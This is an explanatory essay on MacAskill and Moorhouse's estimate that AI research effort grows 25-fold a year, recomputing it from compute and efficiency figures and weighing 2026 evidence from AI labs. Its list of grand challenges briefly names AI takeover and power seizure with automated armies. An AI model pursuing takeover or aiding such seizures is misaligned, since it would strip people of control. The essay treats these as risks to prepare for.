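# MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year

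## What the paper argues and what its terms mean

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is a paper about how fast technology would advance if AI systems could do the thinking of human researchers. They estimate that the research effort AI systems supply grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. They conclude that once AI can replace human researchers, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

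MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, wrote *What We Owe The Future* and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Moorhouse studied philosophy at Cambridge and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre. They wrote the paper at Forethought, which its *About us* page describes as a non-profit company in Oxford, funded by private donors, that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. MacAskill and three colleagues started the group in mid-2024, according to their launch post, *Forethought*. Forethought published the paper on its website on 11 March 2025. A version followed on the preprint server arXiv in June, and the website text has changed slightly since then.

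Most of the paper's figures on AI come from other people's measurements, and its model of technological progress comes from economists who study long-run growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own contribution is the reasoning that connects the two.

### The argument in three steps

1. AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort.
2. AI research effort will probably catch up with human research effort, and will go on growing quickly after that.
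3. The extra effort will speed up technological progress about tenfold or more, even though research has diminishing returns and some experiments are slow.

Catching up matters because growth in AI research effort raises the total much more once AI supplies a large share of it. If AI supplies one unit of effort for every thousand that people supply, and in a year AI effort multiplies by 25 while human effort grows by 4%, the total rises by only 6.4%. If AI and people start with equal amounts, the same growth rates multiply the total by 13. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore hold, in March 2025, that AI effort was growing 25-fold a year while the world's total research effort was still growing by less than 5% a year.

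The paper's forecast of a century of progress in a decade counts the ten years from soon after AI catches up with human researchers, whenever that happens, and not from 2025. The date is a separate and less certain guess. The forecast could still come true if AI took until 2040 to catch up, but it would fail if AI research effort stopped growing quickly after catching up.

### Measuring research effort

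MacAskill and Moorhouse use *AI research effort* to mean all the research-relevant thinking that the world's running AI systems contribute at a given time. The term covers research *by* AI on any subject, from algebra to vaccines, and not just research *about* AI. They measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. Because these researchers work remotely, the measure includes only what someone can do at a computer. It excludes growing cell cultures and running a pilot plant, which becomes important at the third step, where thinking has to turn into technology.

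MacAskill and Moorhouse infer the growth of AI research effort from statistics about computing, since nobody observes that effort directly. They state the result as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so growth of 4% is a factor of 1.04. Their illustrative starting point is 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, in a world with roughly ten million human researchers. If AI research effort grew by a factor of 25 a year and the number of human researchers by a factor of 1.04, after one year there would be the equivalent of 2.5 million AI researchers and 10.4 million human ones. After two years there would be 62.5 million and 10.8 million.

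MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that AI effort grows at least 600 times faster than human effort. They get this ratio by comparing yearly percentage increases, which are 2,400% for AI (a 25-fold rise) and 4% for humans. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, because AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks at that rate and human effort about every 18 years. The gap is very large on either measure, but the 600 figure results from measuring growth over a whole year and doesn't show how soon AI overtakes people.

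*Parity* is the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the illustration above, that means a contribution worth ten million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity this way in a footnote, but in the main text they also describe it as AI systems being able, collectively, to do almost all the research thinking that humans can. AI could meet the first description without meeting the second. For example, AI that carried out every calculation and wrote every program in science, but could not choose a good research question, might well double the output of research. Further copies of it might then add little, because research would be held up until people chose the questions. The forecast of rapid growth after parity is therefore much safer if AI can do nearly the whole job.

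The remaining terms describe the sources of the growth. Developers first train an AI model by adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well, and then run it to get answers. Running a trained model is called *inference*.

*Training compute* is the amount of computation used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when a better method gets the same result with half the computation. *Effective training compute* combines the two by treating better methods as if they were extra computation. Its growth is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses three times as much computation as last year, with methods twice as efficient, has six times the effective training compute.

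*Inference compute* is the computation available for running trained models. *Inference efficiency* is how much output of a fixed quality a given amount of inference compute yields. If the world has twice the inference compute and uses it three times as efficiently, it can run six times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse get their 25-fold estimate from the same multiplication with larger numbers.

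Finally, a *software feedback loop* is a process in which AI improves AI software, and the resulting better AI improves the software further, with no added hardware. The loop would make growth faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reach their conclusion even in a conservative scenario that leaves it out.

### A century in a decade

To convey what such a speed-up would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Astronauts first land on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days.

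MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course and finish sooner. But people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen quite differently and taken far more risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the experiment, in which the century keeps its real length and inventions but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

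Institutions have the same problem, because many of them work to fixed schedules. One of the paper's examples is the American drug regulator, which has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times faster, a 15-day notice period would cover as much change as five months do now.

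Technology would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields where researchers can make much progress through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The "century" is therefore an average across fields, and the accelerated decade would produce a different mix of inventions from a normal century.

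For their calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technological progress by *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery that sells 10% more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 10%. Economists commonly treat an economy's TFP as a measure of its level of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse take growth of 1.25% a year as the normal pace. At that pace, TFP grows about 3.5-fold in a hundred years, so a *century in a decade* means the same growth in ten years, or about 13% a year.

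The economic definition is much narrower than the thought experiment, which is there to make the reader feel the pace of change. The paper's discussion opens with a list of what the past century brought, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, decolonisation and existentialism. None of these shows up straightforwardly in how much an economy produces from its workers and machines. The calculation supports a claim about productivity, so a decade could meet the definition with far less than a century's worth of new philosophy or politics, or fail to meet it despite astonishing advances in pure mathematics.

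### What the estimate is for

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper mainly to argue that people should prepare for more than the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, which means making its goals fit human interests. They disagree with a view they find common among people who expect such AI. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if developers fail to align the AI, and the AI solves every other problem if they succeed, so alignment is the only thing worth working on in advance.

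Against it they set a list of *grand challenges*, by which they mean developments where good or bad handling would make a large difference to how well life goes, now and in the future. AI takeover is on the list, but so are these:

- A small group could seize a country with the help of loyal automated armies and bureaucracies.
- Technology could produce new bioweapons, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones.
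- Societies would have to decide whether digital minds have rights.
- Countries and companies could race to claim resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an *industrial explosion* to follow the technological explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without depending on human labour.

The estimate matters because it affects how quickly these problems would arrive. Governments could deal with many of them one at a time and learn from their mistakes if they had a hundred years, but not if they had ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that aligned superintelligence would often come too late to help. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize power before superintelligence existed to prevent it. Some agreements are also easiest to reach early. The United States and China might both agree to share the benefits of superintelligence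 while neither knows who will build it first, because each would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting power to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one country had built it, that country would no longer have this reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even. They see a real possibility that it starts in the next ten years, but they allow that progress in AI could stall. Their practical advice rests on weaker assumptions than their forecast does. Much of the preparation they recommend takes few resources, and they compare it to buying home insurance before there is any sign of a fire.

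### Forerunners

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Unlike Good, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not need this feedback loop, because growth in the amount of AI thinking is enough on its own for their conclusion.

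A closer comparison is the "compressed 21st century" of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years, and he too counted from the arrival of powerful AI. He reasoned from his own experience as a biologist. He guessed that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in the field, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology as a whole, and they try to derive it from the growth rate of AI research effort.

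## How the figure of 25 times a year is calculated

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets the figure of 25 by multiplying two estimates. Inference efficiency improves about tenfold a year and inference compute grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of equally capable AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). The efficiency estimate is much weaker than the compute estimate, which is fairly solid. Other reasonable values for efficiency bring the total down to between 7 and 19.

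### The inputs

The calculation starts with the growth in training compute, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at 4.5x a year since 2010. They take this figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Many of the underlying figures are informal guesses about what companies did, and the 90% confidence interval for 2022–2024 alone ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

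MacAskill and Moorhouse take their figure for algorithmic efficiency, a 3x improvement a year, from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Multiplying this by the 4.5x annual growth in training compute gives 13.5x annual growth in effective training compute. They write this as "over 10x" and use 10 from there on. They then assume that inference efficiency improves at the same rate as effective training compute, which gives the first 10 in the multiplication.

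The figure of 2.5x a year for inference compute is based on two rough estimates. The first is that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in use has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, and inference compute will grow at the same rate if developers keep dividing their chips about evenly between training models and running them. The second is that the revenue of large AI companies grows two- to threefold a year and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, which gives about 2.7x.

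Epoch AI's newer estimate is a little higher, with the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers growing 3.3x a year since 2022. But sales are growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate, so 2.5x still seems a sensible input.

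### Why 25 is meant as a lower bound

The calculation assumes that developers put every gain from training into running more copies of a model at a fixed level of ability. It also assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute and that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that there is room for disagreement about the last assumption.

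Developers can also use better training to make models smarter, and they mostly do, since people tend to use models close to the best available. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that smarter models are often worth far more than extra copies. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested. If developers choose smarter models because these are more useful than extra copies, research effort should grow at least as fast as it would from copies alone.

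That reasoning seems right, but it only makes 25 a lower bound if the 10 and the 2.5 are themselves correct.

The higher figure of 75x also includes *post-training enhancements*, improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or having it write several answers and pick the best. Anthropic informally estimated in its safety policy that these contributed a further 3x a year. With these included, effective training compute grows about 30x a year, and AI research effort grows 30 × 2.5 = 75x a year.

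This step has two problems. First, many post-training enhancements work by having the model produce longer reasoning, so each copy takes more compute to run. Second, part of the evidence for the original 10x is the falling price of reaching a given test score. Those prices are for finished models, so they already include any gains from post-training, and multiplying by another 3 counts those gains twice.

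### Does inference efficiency really improve tenfold a year?

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the 10x with a fall in prices and with a rule about how training affects running costs.

In November 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By early 2025, a cloud company was charging about $0.04 per million tokens for Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73.0%. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this 500-fold drop in price as about 10x a year. Their figure is cautious, because a 500-fold drop over the 2.3 years before they published is closer to 15x a year.

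However, a price can fall without any gain in efficiency. In 2022 OpenAI had few competitors and could charge a premium, whereas any cloud company can run Llama, so companies that sell access to it have to compete on price.

Cheaper chips also lower token prices, and the calculation counts this gain twice. Suppose chips halve in price and nothing else changes. Tokens then cost half as much, and a company with a fixed budget can own twice as many chips and run twice as many AI researchers. Multiplying the twofold fall in price by the twofold growth in computing would wrongly give four times as many. Dividing the 10x by 1.35x, MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure for the yearly gain in computation per dollar, leaves 7.4x and lowers the total from 25x to 18.5x.

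Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, which carry little premium because anyone can run them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left about 3x a year. Multiplying that by 2.5x for inference compute gives 7.5x.

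But their 3x is an average and may be too low for research. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. An AI researcher presumably needs abilities closer to the highest band.

The newest price series shows the same pattern. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of achieving a fixed score fell 13x a year across five benchmarks. The cost fell at a rate of 75x a year just after a model first reached a given score, and at 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the steep early fall is unrelated to efficiency. The 13x figure therefore supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's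 10x as a statement about prices, but it also includes the effects of changes in chip prices and profit margins.

#### The square-root relation

The other support for the 10x figure is a rule that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. The footnote to this rule in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two relations that are inconsistent with each other.

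In an experiment by Jones (2021) with a simple board game, ten times more computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, so the rule, if anything, understates the gain.

The other concerns language models, and is a derivation from work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

1. Training compute is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data.
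2. For a given amount of training compute, the best results come from increasing size and data in about equal proportion.
3. If a better method allows an equally good model to be X times smaller, the model also needs X times less data, so training it takes X² times less computation.
4. The cost of running a model is proportional to its size, so that cost falls only by a factor of X.

Under this relation, doubling running efficiency requires a fourfold increase in effective training compute. A tenfold increase in effective training compute therefore raises running efficiency by a factor of only √10 ≈ 3.2, and AI research effort grows by a factor of 3.2 × 2.5 ≈ 8 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this relation in the footnote but use the one-for-one rule in the main text.

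The one-for-one rule has some basis, because developers can train a small model for longer than usual, using more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that techniques of this sort can each cut the compute needed to run a model by about a factor of ten, in return for increasing training compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. But a technique that saves a factor of ten in total can't save another factor of ten every year, so the square root seems a better guide to a trend that has to last.

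It counts only the gains from making models smaller, but companies also get better at running a model of a given size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes one method, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Chips are also getting better at running models, because memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate text, is growing faster than raw computing power.

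In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6x. The 4.6x figure combines chip sales with an index of how well chips run models, so it appears to leave out improvements in the models themselves. Replacing 2.5 with 4.6 and using the square root gives 3.2 × 4.6 ≈ 14.5x a year, although a single year of data is weak evidence.

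| Method | Yearly growth in AI research effort | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper's estimate with post-training gains | 75x | 1.9 months |
| Paper's main estimate | 25x | 2.6 months |
| Main estimate without the double-counted chip prices | 18.5x | 2.9 months |
| Square root, with 2026 growth in agent capacity | 14.5x | 3.1 months |
| Square root, with 2.5x for inference compute | 8x | 4.0 months |
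| Gundlach and colleagues' 3x, with 2.5x for inference compute | 7.5x | 4.1 months |

Token usage provides a rough check on the paper's figure. According to Epoch AI, the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about 10x a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. These counts don't adjust for changes in model quality, and they include a lot of text unrelated to research, but their growth is at least in the same range as the paper's figure.

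The lower estimates weaken the argument less than the gap between 8 and 25 suggests. In the illustration with 100,000 AI researchers and ten million human ones, AI researchers would outnumber humans after about 2.3 years at 8x a year, compared with 1.4 years at 25x. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after parity assumes growth of only 5x a year.

### Where the 4% comes from

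MacAskill and Moorhouse take their growth rate for human research effort from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates it at 4.3% a year for 1930–2015. They round this to 4% and expect growth to slow eventually, because the number of researchers can't outgrow the population for ever, and the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year.

According to a paper on the OECD's website, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research and development by scientists' wages instead of counting researchers. This gives the number of scientists who could have been hired if all the money had gone on salaries. A laboratory that spends one scientist's yearly pay on a microscope therefore adds one "effective researcher" for that year.

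MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this measure as worldwide, but the series appears to cover only the United States. Slides by Bloom and colleagues show that they took research spending from the American national accounts and productivity growth from the American Bureau of Labor Statistics. The comparison is therefore between the growth of AI research effort worldwide and the growth of human research effort in one country. World research effort may have grown faster than America's, particularly as China expanded its universities and laboratories, but it would have to grow implausibly fast to change the conclusion. Even at 8% a year, human research effort would take nine years to double.

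The paper's 600-fold comparison of growth in AI and human research effort, (25 − 1) ÷ 0.04, holds only for growth measured over a year. The same two trends give a ratio of 94 over a month and about 7,600 over two years. The ratio of their doubling times is about 82 (ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04) whatever the period. If AI research effort grew 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold, the paper's method would give 175 and the doubling times would give 53.

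### Objections to the growth rates

In 2025 James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objected that the comparison is unfair to human researchers. He argued that the AI figure includes gains from extra computing power and better methods, while the human figure leaves out the faster computers and better tools that people also get every year. One reply was that computing power limits AI far more than people, and that extra computing power directly adds AI researchers, while a new human researcher takes decades to raise and train. Fodor answered that if computing is so valuable to AI researchers for analysing data and running experiments, it should be valuable to human researchers too.

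Fodor has a point, but two features of the measures weaken it. Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, so their 4.3% already includes growth in laboratories' spending on computers and equipment, though not improvements in what each dollar buys. And MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort by the number of people who would be needed to do the same work without frontier AI, so when an AI tool makes a chemist twice as productive, the gain counts as AI research effort.

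Fodor also argued that the inputs depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably spend less on chips, and several factors would fall together. This doesn't affect the estimate of present growth, since one can multiply growth rates measured over the same years whether or not they have a common cause. It does affect the forecast, because growth could slow much more sharply than if the factors varied independently.

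His remaining objection was that new technologies often improve quickly at first and then slow down, as the cost of sequencing genomes did. He saw signs of a slowdown in GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that improved only modestly on earlier ones, and in the mixed reception of Meta's Llama 4. One of the paper's two authors replied, agreeing that GPT-4.5 had been disappointing and that nobody can assume trends will continue. But he argued that the computation used in training had already grown about a hundred-million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so there was no particular reason to expect the trend to break next. He added that new sources of progress could take over from old ones.

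Later data suggest that both were partly right. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model that has finished its main training run, but has had no post-training, predicts text it hasn't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) pointed out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stalled, much as Fodor suspected.

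The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which measures overall progress by combining many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose between 3x and 18x a year, and that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher running costs. Gains that come with higher running costs make AI researchers more capable but don't increase their number.

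Progress in pretraining then sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express pretraining loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

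The measurement holds the test text fixed, using a sample of OpenAI's own code. It doesn't hold training compute fixed, so it can't separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, and it doesn't include the cost of running the models. It therefore can't confirm or refute the 25x. It is relevant only to part of the improvement in ability that MacAskill and Moorhouse left out of their baseline. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

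It is also unclear how long the faster fall will last. OpenAI's test sample is small, and according to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, on far more computing power than it could use before. If so, the steep stretch since February 2026 is mostly OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow once the backlog runs out.

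## Whether AI will match human research effort, and how fast it would then grow

AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year for a long time while the world's total research effort barely changed. In the table, year 0 is the example of 100,000 AI researchers among ten million human ones, and the same growth rates are applied to the two years before and after.

| Year | AI researchers | Human researchers | Growth in the total since the year before |
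| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 160 | 9.2 million | |
| −1 | 4,000 | 9.6 million | 4% |
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 million | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 10.4 million | 28% |
| 2 | 62.5 million | 10.8 million | 468% |

AI effort grows equally fast in every row, but nearly all of its effect on the total comes in the last two. The forecast is therefore right only if this growth lasts until AI effort roughly matches human effort, and then continues for years.

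### How much room the trends have left

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of electricity, probably within a decade. They assume that algorithmic efficiency will keep improving about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in compute would therefore bring an 835-fold gain in efficiency, which they round up to 1,000. Inference compute growing 2.5x a year for ten years gives another factor of 10,000.

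Multiplying the three gives growth by a factor of 10¹¹ in ten years, or about 12x a year. In a faster scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse add a software feedback loop that improves algorithmic efficiency by a further factor of a million.

| | Rate in 2025 | Next ten years, no feedback loop | Next ten years, with feedback loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4.5x a year | 2.5x a year (10⁴ in total) | 2.5x a year (10⁴) |
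| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x (10³) | 8x (10⁹) |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2.5x (10⁴) | 2.5x (10⁴) |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | at least 12x (10¹¹) | at least 50x (10¹⁷) |

The paper's main text gives 10¹⁶ for the faster scenario, about 40x a year, because it gives ten million times a million as a trillion instead of ten trillion. The table gives the correct product.

A bigger problem is that the paper's illustration of the 10,000-fold limit counts from GPT-4, which came out two years before the paper. If training runs grew 4.5x a year in between, 20-fold of that growth had already happened. The same method then leaves about 500-fold growth in training compute and 90-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which lowers the slower scenario from 12x a year to about 7x. Also applying the square-root relation between training compute and the compute needed to run a model lowers it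 to about 4x.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is true, but the growth would be far less than their forecast needs. Growing 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400%. A hundredth of that is 24% a year, which compounds to less than a ninefold increase in ten years, and they calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs an increase of about 600-fold.

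### The case for parity in 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that AI would match human research effort within two decades, and their evidence came mostly from tests. GPT-4 did little better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored experts. OpenAI's o3 could fix about 72% of a standard set of real software problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems, the best systems matched experts when the time limit was around four hours or less.

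They also cited a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, and at that pace they would grow from o3's level of about 110 minutes to a month of full-time work in just under four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a range of three to six years.

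They also pointed out that GPT-4, a useful assistant, had up to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which was barely coherent. They expected another increase of that size in a little over four years, counting post-training enhancements. They thought this increase, perhaps combined with a software feedback loop, was fairly likely to produce models better at research than the best people.

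Fodor objected that none of this measures the ability to do research. Psychologists rely on a human intelligence test only after checking that it predicts performance on other tasks, and few people had done the same for AI benchmarks. Models may also have seen the questions during training, and they often fail on slightly altered versions of familiar problems. He knew of no case in which a language model had greatly accelerated any part of science.

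Moorhouse agreed that benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work. In his example, if AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster but can't do the rest, the researcher gets at most 25% more done. He added that models couldn't reliably carry out long tasks and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experts pick up on the job. He still thought their abilities were broad, because he expected the best models to do well on most of any varied list of mental tasks drawn up in advance. But he thought it unlikely that technology would be advancing ten times faster across the board by 2030.

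The paper's text also became more cautious. The June 2025 version on arXiv calls it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers "within the coming years". The later website version changes this to "within the coming decade or two", and adds that high scores on GPQA don't mean a model is close to replacing PhD-level researchers and that further scaling might bring diminishing gains.

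### The evidence from 2026

Some of Fodor's objections have since become much weaker. By October 2026, language models were clearly contributing to research. That month OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so people still had to check the model's work.

The most detailed evidence on AI's share of research work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long the company's agents run with how long its researchers work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code and running it. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

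The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises a later OpenAI report, gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October. If the two figures are comparable, running time grew by about 84% in two months, compared with 71% for a quantity that grows 25-fold a year. But OpenAI's staff were still adopting agents, and growth from adoption can't continue once everyone uses them all day.

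Running time also differs from research effort as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed task still adds a full agent-workday. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March, although researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

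One of OpenAI's survey questions comes closer to the paper's definition. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's output by about 1.7. At parity, they would double it, and people would give up half the team. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that 5.7 agent-workdays contribute about as much as two-thirds of a human workday.

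METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reaches a similar number by a different method. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate of 1.9 is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

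Together these figures suggest that AI at the leading AI companies is approaching parity in the sense that its contribution is equivalent to doubling the human researchers. They are much weaker evidence of parity in the stronger sense, where AI can do almost all of the thinking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a measure closer to the stronger sense, the share of the company's AI research and development work led by its model Claude. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

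Agents most obviously lacked judgement about what to try next. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they said AI had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas for long.

All of this concerns AI research, which suits AI unusually well. Much of the work is programming, experiments often give a clear score, and the companies can give their own staff as many agents as they like. Parity in the paper means matching the world's ten million or so researchers, most of whom work in other fields. Even so, the speed of the change in 2026 makes "within the coming years" look like a better guess than "decade or two". That speed doesn't show that Moorhouse was wrong about 2030, since a tenfold speed-up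 across all technology would require much more than parity in one field.

### The software feedback loop

AI that improves AI software wouldn't necessarily start a lasting feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many inventions help their own inventors a little without causing runaway growth. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914, presumably sped up research at Xerox, including research on photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once.

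For the loop to sustain itself, doubling the research that goes into software must at least double the software's performance. Suppose that better software has just doubled the number of AI researchers the chips can run:

- If doubling all research to date doubles performance, the next doubling of performance takes twice as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same time.
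- If doubling research quadruples performance, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, and arrives in about 70% of the time.
- If doubling research multiplies performance by 1.4, the next doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long, so progress slows down.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software that suggest the condition generally holds. Drawing on an analysis by Tom Davidson and others, they estimate a roughly even chance that progress will accelerate. Fodor replied that the data cover only four narrow fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The computer vision data cover ten years and the reinforcement learning data only four. The study that produced the estimates also reports serious problems with its methods.

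Moorhouse pointed to a more detailed analysis of AI research by Daniel Eth and Davidson. He also doubted that returns would fall faster in a broad field than in a narrow one, since there are probably fewer ways to improve, for example, a program that only plays draughts. But he wasn't strongly convinced that the loop would happen, and put the probability at perhaps 40%.

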